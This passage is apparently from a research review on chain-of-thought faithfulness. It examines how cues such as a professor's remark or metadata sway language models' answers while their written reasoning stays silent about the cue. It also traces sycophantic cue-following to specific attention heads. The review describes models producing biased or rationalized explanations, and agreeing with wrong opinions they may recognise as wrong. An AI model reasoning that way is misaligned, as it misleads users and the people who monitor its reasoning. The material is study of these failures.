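The most serious limitation for separating the routes is that Zaman and Srivastava's direct effect also includes the hidden-state route, because only the words of the reasoning stay fixed. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) would count that route as indirect, since they treat information from the prompt that survives in the reasoning's hidden states as part of the reasoning's contribution. Their method, *CASE*, is meant to make answers depend more on the reasoning. It blocks attention from the answer to the prompt when the model writes its answer, but leaves those states as they are.

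Wang and colleagues also tried deleting the prompt and having the model compute the states from the reasoning text alone, and they report that accuracy and faithfulness were both worse than with blocked attention. This suggests that the states held useful information from the prompt that was missing from the written reasoning. Their models were specially trained to answer this way, so the result may not hold for ordinary models. Still, the large direct effects of metadata could come from the model copying a letter at the answer position, from states altered during the reasoning, or from both.

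### Replacing the reasoning with three dots

Zaman and Srivastava also removed the reasoning altogether. They took the switches that a judge model had classed as silent, kept the cue in the prompt, replaced the reasoning with "..." and asked for the answer again. The table gives the share of cases on OpenbookQA in which the cued answer survived, out of those with usable reasoning:

| Model | Professor | Metadata | Black squares |
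|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 85% of 233 | 92% of 484 | 41% of 27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70% of 54 | 64% of 36 | 46% of 39 |
| Llama-3-8B | 71% of 24 | 69% of 16 | 0% of 3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88% of 120 | 99.8% of 471 | 50% of 6 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 44% of 55 | 75% of 146 | 28% of 65 |

At least for Gemma, the cued answer survived less often on the larger ARC-Easy set, at 55% for the professor cue and 81% for the metadata cue. In every model, the black-squares cue had the lowest survival rate on OpenbookQA, which is consistent with its larger indirect effects.

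If the model still gives the cued answer, the cue was enough to produce it without any written argument. This held for 470 of 471 questions with Llama-3.3-70B and the metadata cue. However, the model may not have used the direct route in the original run. Suppose the metadata led it to write an argument for B, and that argument would have produced B even without the metadata at the answer position. If the direct route was also sufficient, the model would still answer B after three dots replaced the argument. The test therefore can't show whether the direct route or the written argument produced the original answer.

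The cue can also sway the answer more easily with the three dots, because they contain no competing argument. The direct effect measures whether the cue can lead the model to answer B when the written reasoning favors C. With the dots, the cue only has to outweigh the model's guess without reasoning, and that guess could be B even on the plain prompt. Zaman and Srivastava's test includes no run that omits both the cue and the reasoning, so it can't identify those cases.

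How much a model knows also affects the result. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave four open models the same exam questions in eight languages, without cues, and either replaced the reasoning with dots or changed one word in it to its opposite. On knowledge questions, these changes mattered more in languages with less training text, such as Yoruba, where the models presumably could not recall the answer. The one-word change affected 4% of answers to knowledge questions in English and 35% in Yoruba. The survival rate therefore depends partly on the questions, and the rates for school science may be a poor guide to harder material.

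When the model no longer gives the cued answer in this test, Zaman and Srivastava count the original reasoning as faithful because it affected the answer. But that effect did not necessarily come from the reasoning's words. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edited models' knowledge to establish which of two explanations matched the reason for an answer. All the measures they tested, including the one with filler dots, often did no better than a random baseline at picking the right explanation.

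Llama-3-8B is a special case because only 24 of its 175 silent switches under the professor cue on OpenbookQA came with usable reasoning. In most of the others, the reasoning was empty or contained only end-of-text markers, so the cue cannot have worked through a written argument. It may have made the model skip its reasoning, which also changes the text, but in a very different way from biasing an argument.

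In another test from the same study, Zaman and Srivastava changed the model's weights by training it to "unlearn" one reasoning step at a time. They then had it answer the prompt with the cue, without writing any reasoning, to see whether its answer changed. They counted a reasoning text as faithful if unlearning any one of its steps changed the answer. On OpenbookQA with the professor cue, 32 of 34 eligible texts from Llama-3.2-3B and 25 of 191 from Gemma counted as faithful.

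We can learn little about the text route from these figures. The test applies only where the model already gives the cued answer without reasoning, and no reasoning text is present when the researchers check for a change. The test can show that an answer depends on knowledge related to a step, but not that the model reached the answer by writing the step down.

The result also depends on how strong the unlearning is. In trials with Gemma on ARC-Easy without cues, the share of texts that counted as faithful rose from 3% at the lowest learning rate to 100% at the highest, while the share of unrelated answers that stayed the same fell from 100% to 31%. Zaman and Srivastava chose settings that left unrelated answers mostly unchanged. But in the comparison above, unlearning reduced the probability of the targeted steps by 32% in Llama-3.2-3B and by 13% in Gemma, which could explain part of the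 gap between the two models.

### Can omission be mere incompleteness?

Zaman and Srivastava use these results to support their argument that reasoning which omits a cue may be merely incomplete. If so, they reason, a model that gets more chances to explain itself should eventually mention the cue. They sampled 128 runs per question and looked at those that ended in the cued answer. With $n$ such runs, $a$ of which acknowledge the cue, the chance that a random set of $k$ contains at least one acknowledgment is

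$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-a}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With the professor cue, Gemma's average came close to 0.9 at $k = 16$. The other two small models stayed below 0.5, while Llama-3.3-70B exceeded 0.8 at $k = 32$. The measure rose slowly with the metadata cue and hardly at all with black squares. The exceptions were Qwen and, on StrategyQA, Llama-3.2-3B, for which it rose steadily with both cues.

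The formula's value can't fall as $k$ grows, and it rises whenever some but not all of the runs mention the cue, whatever the reason. The steady rise is therefore weak evidence for incompleteness, contrary to what Zaman and Srivastava argue. They also argue that if acknowledgments occurred at random, all the cues should show similar growth, but different base rates are enough to make one curve steep and another nearly flat. In Gemma's single runs on ARC-Easy, the judge found an acknowledgment in 17% of switches for the professor cue and 0.4% for the metadata cue. Sixteen independent draws at those rates would include at least one acknowledgment 95% of the time for the professor cue and 7% for the metadata cue. These figures are rough because real questions differ from one another, but they reproduce the contrast without assuming incompleteness.

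The judge, a small open model called gpt-oss-20b, was also a source of error. Zaman and Srivastava compared its verdicts with their own on 100 switches and found a precision of 36%, a recall of 31% and an overall accuracy of 80%. These figures imply that the human readers found an acknowledgment in about 16 texts, and that the judge caught 5 of those and wrongly flagged 9 others. Labeling every text as having no acknowledgment would have been 84% accurate. GPT-4o wrongly flagged only one of the same texts, but missed 12 of the 16 acknowledgments.

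By these counts, about one in eight texts in the silent group don't belong there because the judge missed an acknowledgment. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated the three-dots and unlearning tests on texts that contained no words from the cue, and the overall trends did not change. They consider false alarms less worrying because their analysis concerns silent texts. That is true of those two tests, but faithful@k counts acknowledgments, so a single false alarm among the $k$ texts is enough to score a success. If the judge wrongly flagged 11% of silent texts at random, a set of sixteen texts that never acknowledged the cue would pass 84% of the time. The nearly flat curves for black squares suggest that the judge makes this mistake less often with that cue, so the false alarms may occur mostly in texts that mention the professor without relying on the remark.

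Judges apply different standards, so a better judge would not resolve the question. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same switches with three methods and found that Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of twelve models under one and seventh under another. Even a perfect judge could not rule out that, on the same question, some runs rely on the remark in the text while others copy the letter directly. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that faithful@k can't determine whether this happens for an individual question.

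The indirect effects support the incompleteness argument better, because they show that silent reasoning can influence the answer. But a text can influence the answer and still mislead a reader about why the model gave it. In one of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, a model has to say what kind of electrical path a computer needs. On the plain prompt, it correctly answers "closed". When metadata points to "open", it writes that electricity needs an unobstructed path and concludes that the path must be open. A reader would see a confusion about circuits and have no reason to suspect the metadata. The sentence about obstruction may well have helped produce the answer, but the model probably wrote it because of the cue.

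Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi found evidence that this is a general difficulty in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026). They compared human judgments of faithfulness for 633 reasoning texts with a standard measure of how much the answer depends on each step. Texts that people judged unfaithful scored higher on dependence than those judged faithful. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can recover the answer when a step is missing, whereas removing a step is more likely to change the answer when the argument was built around an answer already chosen.

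## Moving reasoning written under a cue into a prompt without it

Zaman and Srivastava moved each reasoning text as a whole, so their indirect effect can't show which part changed the answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues moved texts one sentence at a time. They used DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its much larger R1. They asked it each MMLU question 100 times with a professor's remark in favor of a wrong option and 100 times without it, and kept 40 questions on which the remark raised that option's share of the answers by more than 10 percentage points. For each of these questions, they picked by hand one chain of thought that ended in the cued answer and never mentioned the professor.

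Then they took the remark out of the prompt, gave the model the question and the first sentence of the chosen text as the start of its own reasoning, and sampled 100 continuations. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. This produces a curve for each problem of how often the model gives the cued answer as its final answer after each added sentence.

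The curves usually rise gradually, and no single sentence decides the answer. If the cue had only changed how the model framed the question, the curves would have jumped near the start. If it had led the model into glaring errors, the model would probably have backtracked once the cue was removed. *Thought Branches* only plots the curves, but *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, a later analysis of the released data, gives averages for 28 distinct questions. The model reached the cued answer in 30.3% of runs with none of the reasoning moved and in 99.3% with all of it moved.

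### Why a gradual rise points to the text route

If the cue acted only by the direct route, at the point where the model states its answer, the earlier reasoning would be ordinary reasoning, which favors another option on most of these problems. Under the plain prompt, the cued answer would then stay rare until the sentence that states it, where the curve would jump. A gradual rise means that earlier sentences already made the cued answer more likely. The hidden-state route can't explain a gradual rise either, because the network computed new states for the moved words without the cue in context.

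The author of the later analysis also gave the texts to two smaller models:

| Model that continued the text | Problems | Cued answer, nothing moved | Cued answer, whole text moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, which wrote the texts | 28 | 30.3% | 99.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 36 | 28.7% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36 | 30.6% | 77.1% |

Neither of the smaller networks had processed the professor's remark, so the words alone must have changed their answers.

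Qwen3-1.7B had a different training history from the other two models, and its results varied more between problems. On seven of 35 problems, it mostly rejected the reasoning written under the cue but followed reasoning that led to the right answer. On six it did the reverse, and on 18 it followed both. Its answers without any moved text largely predicted this pattern. It resisted reasoning that disagreed with the answer it already favored, whether or not that answer was right, so its resistance doesn't show that it had detected the bias.

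### How small changes in wording add up

On the text route, all the computation still happens in forward passes, but the cue acts in many of them, where it changes the logits of candidate words instead of answer letters. Macar and colleagues call the result "nudged reasoning", in which the cue biases which fact the model recalls, how it presents that fact and whether it goes back over an earlier step.

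A small bias in each sentence can add up to a large change in the answer. In an invented example, a model writes 21 sentences, each favoring either B or C, then gives the answer most of them favor. If each sentence has a 40% chance of favoring B, the model answers B in 17% of runs. A cue that adds 0.4 to each sentence's log-odds of favoring B raises that chance to 50%, and the model then answers B in half of runs. No sentence would look suspicious, because the model often writes the same sentences without the cue. Real sentences also depend on one another, so an early one that favors B may lead to more.

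The cue also seems to affect how often the model reconsiders. Across all the reasoning that Macar and colleagues collected, the word "Wait", which often introduces second thoughts, appeared 30% less often under a cue. They don't say whether they adjusted this figure for text length, so shorter reasoning could account for part of the drop. If the cue suppresses second thoughts, the early parts of the curves understate its influence, because the model continues the moved text without the cue and can return to its usual rate of reconsidering.

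Another experiment in *Thought Branches* had no answer letter for the model to copy. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job, and the researchers varied only the name, which suggested the candidate's gender and ethnicity. They measured how much each kind of sentence in the reasoning changed the rate of "yes" decisions. On one resume, "So maybe he's too senior" lowered that rate by 2.7 points, and the largest effect they list for any resume is 7.5 points. The names changed how often such sentences appeared. In a regression comparing Black women's names with White men's, the sentences the model wrote accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions. This mediation effect was significant for only five of the eight resumes, and a regression can't rule out that something else drove both the sentences and the decisions.

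### What one chosen text per problem can show

All 40 texts ended in the cued answer, because the researchers chose them that way. Such texts tend to produce rising curves even if the cue had no influence on them. Suppose the model answers B in 30% of runs without any cue. If someone takes one of those runs, cuts it after each sentence and samples new continuations, the share of B starts at 30% and ends near 100%, although no professor was ever involved. Averaged over all runs without the cue, including those that end in C, the curve stays at 30%:

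$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[P(B \mid \text{first } i \text{ sentences})\bigr] = P(B)$$

The analysis of the released data gave the 1.5B model reasoning that the 14B model had written without a cue and that ended in the right answer. The right answer's share rose from 33.4% to 90.7%. In the matching comparison, with reasoning written under the cue, the cued answer's share rose from 29.6% to 92.5%. The 1.5B model therefore follows this kind of reasoning about equally well whether it ends in the right answer or the cued one. A large rise shows that the reasoning affects the answer, but it doesn't show that the cue affected the reasoning.

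Evidence for that first link has to come from the shape of the curves together with the way the researchers chose the problems. By the formula for $R$ from the paired test, a cue that raises B from 30% to 40% on a problem must have influenced at least a quarter of the B answers. If it did this only by the direct route, about ten of the 40 texts should argue for another option and switch to B at the very end, or more if the cue often had more than the minimum effect. That many sudden switches would hardly fit the description of the rise as usually gradual, so the cue probably did change the reasoning in many cases. However, Macar and colleagues don't count the exceptions, and this estimate assumes that the silent texts they picked are typical.

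The set of problems also has weaknesses. With 100 runs per version, a difference of 10 points around these rates has a standard error of nearly 7 points, so some problems may have passed the threshold by chance. The 47 problems in the released data include only 38 different questions. The threshold also selects questions on which the model is easily swayed. The moved text might have much less effect on questions where the model almost always gives the same answer.

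Researchers could avoid the main difficulty by moving a random sample of the texts written under the cue, regardless of the answers they reached. Any average rise in B answers above the plain rate would then measure how much the cue had shifted the written reasoning toward B.

### What the test leaves for the other routes

One could measure how much the other routes add by comparing how often the model gives the cued answer after the full transplant with how often it does so when the same text follows the original prompt, which mentions the professor. *Thought Branches* plots the first rate without stating the number and doesn't report the second. The 99.3% from the later analysis means the other routes could add at most 0.7 percentage points on those 28 questions. But a complete chain of thought normally includes its conclusion, which leaves the other routes almost nothing to change, so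 this low limit doesn't show that they are weak.

The comparison would be more useful partway through a text. Suppose that after 15 sentences the model goes on to answer B in 55% of runs without the cue and 75% with it. The 20-point gap would combine the direct route, the hidden-state route and the cue's effect on the sentences the model has yet to write. Asking for the answer immediately after the fifteenth sentence would remove that last effect. Neither *Thought Branches* nor the later analysis reports such a comparison, so the experiment doesn't show what share of the cue's effect goes through the text.

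### Nudging or rationalizing?

Macar and colleagues contrast nudged reasoning with *post-hoc rationalization*, in which the model already has the answer and writes an argument to justify it. They accept that their findings partly fit this description, since the cue does encourage arguments for the cued option, but they think the text is more accurately described as genuine but biased reasoning. One of their arguments is that cues usually don't change the model's answer. In experiments by James Chua and Owain Evans, the answer stayed the same more than 80% of the time.

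This argument is weak, because an attention head that copies the cued letter also fails whenever another option has a large enough lead. The gradual curves are also inconclusive, because a model that had selected B before writing would still produce its argument one sentence at a time, and each sentence could persuade a reader a little more. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, can work backward from a suggested answer to the steps that would produce it. The three-dots test also supports rationalization in some models, since many of them gave the cued answer without any reasoning, but nobody has reported results of that test for these 40 problems.

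Under the nudging view, the model leaves out the cue because mentioning it rarely helps the model reach an answer. The reasoning contains what does help, such as intermediate results, recalled facts and corrections. The model can therefore omit the professor's remark without trying to conceal it.

One objection is that much of the reasoning may not help at all. Tamera Lanham and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), found that cutting reasoning short often left the answer unchanged. The model may write some of the text only because developers trained it to. Defenders of the explanation can reply that checking a hunch is useful even if it usually confirms the hunch, because it will change the answer on a few similar problems. That seems right for questions on which the model wavers, including the 40 in this experiment. On very easy questions, the model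 may well write out its reasoning only because it was trained to.

It is also unclear why biased reasoning sounds so plausible if its purpose is to find the right answer. When the answer doesn't depend on the text, there is no obvious reward for a convincing argument. Models may learn this style on problems where they need the reasoning and carry it over to problems where they don't, since training doesn't penalize it there. This explanation is reasonable but untested, and it would account for plausible rationalizations just as well as plausible nudges.

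Someone who monitors the reasoning faces the same practical problem on both views. Macar and colleagues warn that there may be no single lie to find, because the bias is present throughout the reasoning.

### What biased explanations argue for

Researchers noticed arguments for the cued option well before they could test their effect. Turpin and colleagues reported such arguments in 2023, in the study that introduced the paired test. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option the bias favored and wrote detailed arguments for it when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) gives an example in which the prompt favors B and the model writes that oil can break down and leave more nutrients for plants on balance, which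 contradicts what it wrote without the bias.

Zaman and Srivastava describe several ways silent reasoning changes under a cue. Some texts introduce false facts, and others stretch the meaning of a word, as in the circuit example. In one case, the reasoning reached the cued answer without considering options such as glaciers and grasslands.

Some biased explanations don't support the answer they end with. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used pairs of questions to test models that take images as well as text. The cue pointed to the right answer in one question and the wrong answer in the other. They found many rationalizations, but in a substantial share of explanations the model reasoned correctly toward the right answer and then abruptly switched to another. In one, the model writes that a refrigerator looks smaller and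 farther away than a door, then concludes that the refrigerator is closer to the camera. In these inconsistent explanations, models without reinforcement-learning training for reasoning left out the cue more often than they credited it.

Such a text would produce the curve expected from the direct route, which stays flat or falls until the conclusion and then jumps. Some inconsistent texts are probably ordinary mistakes. GPT-4.1, which sorted the texts, was instructed to flag any sudden reversal and any mismatch between a letter and its option. These also occurred when the cue pointed to the right answer, but they were more common when it pointed to the wrong one, which suggests that the cue caused some of them. Macar and colleagues examined only one text per problem, so they could easily have missed such switches in other runs of the same questions.

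## Patching attention heads to trace the cue to the answer

Transplanting a text into a prompt without the cue tests the effect of the words alone. To trace the cue's effect inside the network, researchers use *activation patching*. They run the model on two prompts, copy one activation from the first run into the second, and measure how the output changes. Gupta and colleagues patched attention heads this way in models that gave an answer letter immediately, with no written reasoning, so the cue could affect the answer only by the direct route.

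### Resetting the output of a head

Gupta and colleagues took questions from MMLU and three other multiple-choice collections, each in a plain version and a version with a cue for a wrong option. They studied the cases where the model answered the plain version correctly but switched to the cued option when the cue was present. For each case, they ran the prompt with the cue and replaced one attention head's output at the answer position with that head's output from the plain prompt. The later layers then computed from the altered hidden state. The patch reversed the switch if the most likely answer letter changed back to the correct one.

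In the earlier example, C had a logit of 2 and B a logit of 0.5. Suppose that with the cue present, three heads each add 0.8 to B's logit, bringing it to 2.9. Resetting one head leaves B at 2.1, still ahead of C. Resetting two leaves it at 1.3, and the answer returns to C. Counting how often resetting a single head reverses the switch can therefore miss a head that supplies a third of the effect.

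Gupta and colleagues ranked the heads by how many switches each one reversed alone. They then reset the best eight or sixteen together and counted the reversals on other switches:

| Model | Eight heads | Sixteen heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 94% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 44% | 58% |

Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8% of the switches. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so the eight that matter make up less than 1% of them. Llama's reversal rate is slightly too high, because two of every ten test switches were also used to select the heads. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the largest model in this test, the effect is spread over more heads, and much larger models may not have a small set of heads responsible for it.

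The table pools four kinds of cue: a user's suggestion that the answer is B, a fabricated earlier answer by the model, an irrelevant fact about option B, and a worked example that shows the same question with the wrong label. To check whether the four kinds share heads, Gupta and colleagues selected the eight heads using three kinds and tested them on the fourth. The heads still reversed 81% to 98% of the switches in Llama-3.1-8B and 60% to 75% in Gemma-2-9B, while random heads averaged between 1% and 6%.

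Of the four cues, the irrelevant fact gives the clearest evidence of what these heads carry. It contains no claim that B is the answer, yet patching heads selected on the other cues reversed 81% of the switches it caused in Llama-3.1-8B. The heads seem to carry the option the model is about to choose, regardless of what led to that choice, and not just a letter copied from the cue.

Resetting a head removes the cue's effect on its output, but it also restores what the head contributed on the plain prompt. If that contribution supported the right answer, C, the patch adds a push toward C as well as removing the push toward B. A reversal rate of 92% therefore doesn't mean that the cue supplied 92% of the push toward B.

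Replacing a head's output with an average value avoids this because it puts nothing useful back. Gupta and colleagues did this to single heads. In four of five models, replacing even the best head they found lowered cue-following by at most one percentage point more than replacing a random head, so no single head is necessary for cue-following in those models. They don't report the same test for eight heads at once, the natural check on the table above.

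### Readers and writers

Gupta and colleagues sort the heads by where they attend. For each question, they find the token that each head attends to most from the answer position. For a *reader*, that token is most often the letter of the cued option. A *writer* usually attends most to some other token, but patching it reverses many switches.

There is little evidence for the relay these labels suggest, in which readers pick up the letter and writers put it into the answer. Resetting any one of the listed readers in Gemma-2-9B or Qwen-2.5-7B reverses almost no switches, and the same is true of two of the three readers in Llama-3.1-8B. Many readers attend to the cued letter but have little measurable effect on the answer.

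The researchers tested the path from readers to writers only in Gemma-2-2b, a small model in which resetting seven heads reverses 80% of the switches that a suggested answer causes. Resetting three early readers reversed 17 of 76 switches, but only one when the three writers were held at the outputs they had under the cue, so that no change could pass through them. Resetting three random heads from the same layers reversed 10 switches, and 3 with the writers held fixed. These results are consistent with a relay from readers to writers, but the writers pass on the effects of many heads, and the readers may not differ much from the others.

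Reader attention is also a poor measure of how much information a head takes from the cue. The cued letter appears elsewhere in the prompt, as an option label and usually in the answer instruction too, and a head may attend to it because the model is already about to choose that option. Gupta and colleagues measured the readers of two other models, Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, on prompts without any cue. The readers attended most to the letter the cue would have named on 22% to 47% of the questions that the model happened to answer with that letter, but on only 4% of those it answered correctly. With the cue present, the figures were 66% to 91% for switched answers and 14% to 18% for answers that stayed correct. Some of the gap between switched and correct answers would therefore exist even if the heads read nothing from the cue. For this reason, Gupta and colleagues treat the measure as descriptive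 and base their causal claims on interventions.

The circuit also works much less well on open trivia questions, where there are no letters to choose. Resetting the heads reversed 16% of the switches in Gemma-2-2b, compared with 1% to 7% for random sets. In Llama-3.1-8B it reversed 4 of 56, one more than the best random set. Resetting the writers alone reversed 10 of the 56, so including the readers seems to have reduced the effect.

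### Turning down attention to the cue

A second intervention acts on the attention weights. Gupta and colleagues multiply the attention that every later position pays to the cue's tokens by a factor $\lambda$, in every layer and head, and rescale the weights so that they still sum to one. If a head gives the cue a total weight of $a$, the new weight is

$$a' = \frac{\lambda a}{1 - a + \lambda a}$$

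With $\lambda = 0.1$, an attention weight of 0.2 on the cue falls to 0.02, but a weight of 0.9, as in the copying example, falls only to 0.47. Heads that attend strongly to the cue are therefore the hardest to suppress.

When the user said "I think the answer is X", with X a wrong answer, Gemma-2-2b chose X on 84% of 80 questions, compared with 14% without the remark. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.1 lowered the rate to 31%, removing about three quarters of the cue's effect. Setting $\lambda$ to zero returned the rate to its level without the cue.

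The result at zero was nearly guaranteed, because the model has almost no way of using the cue once no later position can attend to it. The result confirms that the intervention works but doesn't locate the effect in any particular heads. Applying the same intervention to a model that reasons first would block all three routes together, because the positions of the reasoning could no longer attend to the cue either.

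Scaling also removes most of the benefit of correct cues. When the remark named the correct option, Gemma-2-2b answered 98% of 60 questions correctly. This fell to 67% with $\lambda = 0.1$ and to 57% with $\lambda = 0$, so the scaling again removed about three quarters of the cue's effect. In a smaller run with Llama-3.1-8B, with 40 questions in each group, it removed 85% of the effect of wrong cues and 60% of the effect of correct ones. The method also requires someone to mark where the cue is, which is easy in an experiment but much harder in a real conversation.

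In Gemma-2-2b, the attention of a single writer, head 3 in layer 17, can show which tokens to hide on open trivia questions. When the researchers hid the six tokens that this head attended to most, the model answered 88% of the questions correctly, about the same as when they hid the exact words of the suggested wrong answer (87%). So the head does attend to the cue on these questions. Hiding the six most-attended tokens in prompts without a cue lowered accuracy to 84% on questions the model had previously answered correctly, about the same drop as from hiding a random stretch of text.

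### Where other studies find the heads

Three other studies traced similar behavior to individual heads. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) used passages that argue for a wrong answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used a user's stated opinion. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) examined whether a model that agrees with a mistaken user has detected the mistake.

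| Study | Runs compared | Main intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Cue and no cue | Reset eight heads in Llama-3.1-8B | 92% of switches reversed |
| Sun and colleagues | Persuasive passage and neutral sentence | Reset one head in Llama-3-8B | Probability of the correct option up 47 points |
| Chen and colleagues | Opinion and no opinion | Reset four early heads in Llama-3.1-8B | Cue-following down from 100% to 13.5% |
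| Pandey | Wrong opinion and right opinion | Silence 13 heads in Gemma-2-2B | Agreement with wrong opinions up from 28% to 81% |

The single head in the second row is L17H24 (layer 17, head 24, counting from zero). Gupta and colleagues found their strongest writer at the same position in Llama-3.1-8B, the successor to the model in that row. Two of their other Llama writers, L15H8 and L15H11, are also among the ten strongest heads in the persuasion study. In OLMo-2-7B, where both groups used the same checkpoint, both found that L18H19 was the leading head. The groups used different prompts and questions, so their agreement is good evidence that these heads matter for immediate multiple-choice answers in these models.

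The heads may not be specific to cues. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies heads with the same indices in a task where nobody suggests an answer. The researchers inserted a concept into the model's hidden states at one of ten positions, and the model reported a position. The heads that mattered included L17H24 in Llama-3.1-8B and the leading persuasion heads in Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-12B. When the researchers forced these heads to attend to a different position, the models most often reported that position. The heads seem to be part of a general mechanism for choosing one item from a list, which a cue can redirect.

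Sun and colleagues describe L17H24's role similarly. Its output falls into four clusters, one for each option. The output jumps from the correct option's cluster to the target's when persuasion succeeds, and stays put when it fails. They then gave the head its attention pattern from the neutral prompt, leaving the values it reads unchanged. This raised the probability of the correct option by 42 points, compared with 47 for resetting the whole output. The passage therefore affects the head mainly by changing where it attends.

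L17H24 attends to the list of options, which complicates the idea that it copies a letter out of the cue. Earlier heads attend to key words in the passage and change the hidden states of the option tokens, including the line break that ends an option. L17H24 then attends more to the persuasion target and copies its identity. This may explain why Gupta and colleagues label L17H24 a writer. Their reader label requires attention to the letter itself, so a head that reads the cued option from the end of its line wouldn't qualify.

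Sun and colleagues give better evidence for two stages than the reader-to-writer test in Gemma-2-2b does. When they changed the earlier layers but held the attention of the later heads fixed, the answers hardly changed. When they copied only the resulting attention patterns into a fresh run, much of the change in the answers returned. However, their passages offer arguments, even if bad ones, and a bare cue doesn't, so the result may not apply to bare cues.

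Chen and colleagues also found two stages, but in their study the first takes place at the answer position. They added a third kind of prompt to tell heads that carry the opinion from heads that retrieve an answer, since a switched answer changes both. This prompt contains no opinion, and the correct option and a wrong one trade letters. The model's output letter changes here too, but only because the option it chooses has a new letter. In Llama-3.1-8B, the heads that mattered for the letter swap were in layer 17 or later. The opinion engaged these heads too, along with a group in earlier layers that the letter swap hardly involved.

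Linear probes support the division. From the early heads, they could recover the option the user had named, but they could not recover the correct answer well, even on the plain prompt. Resetting these heads is therefore unlikely to insert the correct answer, which was the problem with resetting the eight heads above. On questions where the opinion had switched every answer, setting a single early head's output to zero also restored up to 44% of the correct answers, while losing at most 6% on the plain prompts. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion was spread over more heads.

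The early heads don't seem to copy a word. When Chen and colleagues replaced the letter in the opinion with a description, such as "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars" for hydrogen, eight of the ten strongest early heads stayed the same. None of the ten met the standard criteria for an *induction head*, the best-known kind of copying head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Chen and colleagues also moved a head's output from one trivia question to an unrelated one. The late heads' outputs transferred the first question's wrong answer, but the early heads' outputs had only about a fifth of that effect. Chen and colleagues conclude that the early heads carry a pointer to the user's preferred answer, which later heads have to look up in the prompt.

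The order of the prompt probably explains part of why a cue acts through the option tokens in one study and at the answer position in the other. The persuasive passages come before the options, so the option tokens can attend to them. In the two-turn version of the opinion experiment, the user disagrees after the options have appeared. Because no position can attend to a later one, the opinion has to reach the answer position without passing through the options. Eight of the ten strongest early heads were again the same in this version. Neither group varied the order to test this explanation.

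Comparing the layers also suggests that the writer heads in Llama-3.1-8B have different functions. L15H8 and L15H11 are in the range of layers where Chen and colleagues find heads that carry an opinion, and L17H24 is in the range where they find heads that retrieve answers. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) patched whole layers while other simulated speakers pressed the model toward a wrong answer, and found that the restoring effect built up between layers 14 and 18, a range that includes all three heads.

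A challenge that suggests no answer works differently from a stated opinion. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", four of the ten strongest early heads in Llama-3.1-8B were the same as for a stated opinion, and some of the others appeared to suppress the model's original answer. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) also describes heads that attend to the user's disagreement while the model gives its second answer. Gupta and colleagues tested their reader and writer heads on this kind of retraction and reversed 75% of cases in Gemma-2-2b but only 44% in Llama-3.1-8B, where the reader heads contributed nothing.

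Pandey found that silencing heads made the model agree more, which seems to contradict all of this, but the difference comes mainly from what is being compared. Both of Pandey's prompts contain an opinion, one wrong and one right, and the method averages each head's output over many questions before comparing the averages. A head that carries whichever answer the user named will carry a different answer each time, so most of its contribution averages out. The remaining signal separates wrong opinions from right ones. Heads with this signal could help the model resist wrong opinions, in which case silencing them would increase agreement. Pandey's example head in Gemma-2-2B, L15H6, isn't one of the seven that Gupta and colleagues found in that model.

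Pandey also found that, across twelve models, between 40% and 87% of the heads most active for wrong opinions were also among the most active when a model judges whether a statement is true. Pandey argues from this overlap that the models detect the error and agree anyway. If so, a model could represent the right answer and still give the cued one, as the direct route requires.

The evidence for this is uneven, however. Patching single heads is a more direct test than comparing the size of their outputs. In Llama-3.1-8B, it showed an overlap of only 3 of the top 15 heads, compared with 10 and 11 in two smaller models. In Qwen3-8B, silencing the shared heads reduced agreement instead of increasing it. These models may well contain a signal that an opinion is wrong, but its effect on the answer seems to vary from model to model.

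Some evidence suggests that small sets of heads explain only part of the effect. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), three forms of sycophancy draw on largely the same heads, but removing the most important heads for one form together disrupted less than 5% of the layer's causal effect. Patching tends to make a mechanism look compact because it identifies heads that are enough to restore an answer. Removing heads tests whether the model needs them, and networks often have others that can do the same job.

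Sun and colleagues used the head-level findings to develop a more selective remedy than turning down all attention to the cue. They trained a small correction to the keys of the decision heads, which raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 percentage points in four models and preserved about 95% of the answers to neutral prompts. But the neutral prompts contained no appeals, so that result doesn't establish that the corrected models would still benefit from an appeal for the right answer.

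### When the model reasons first

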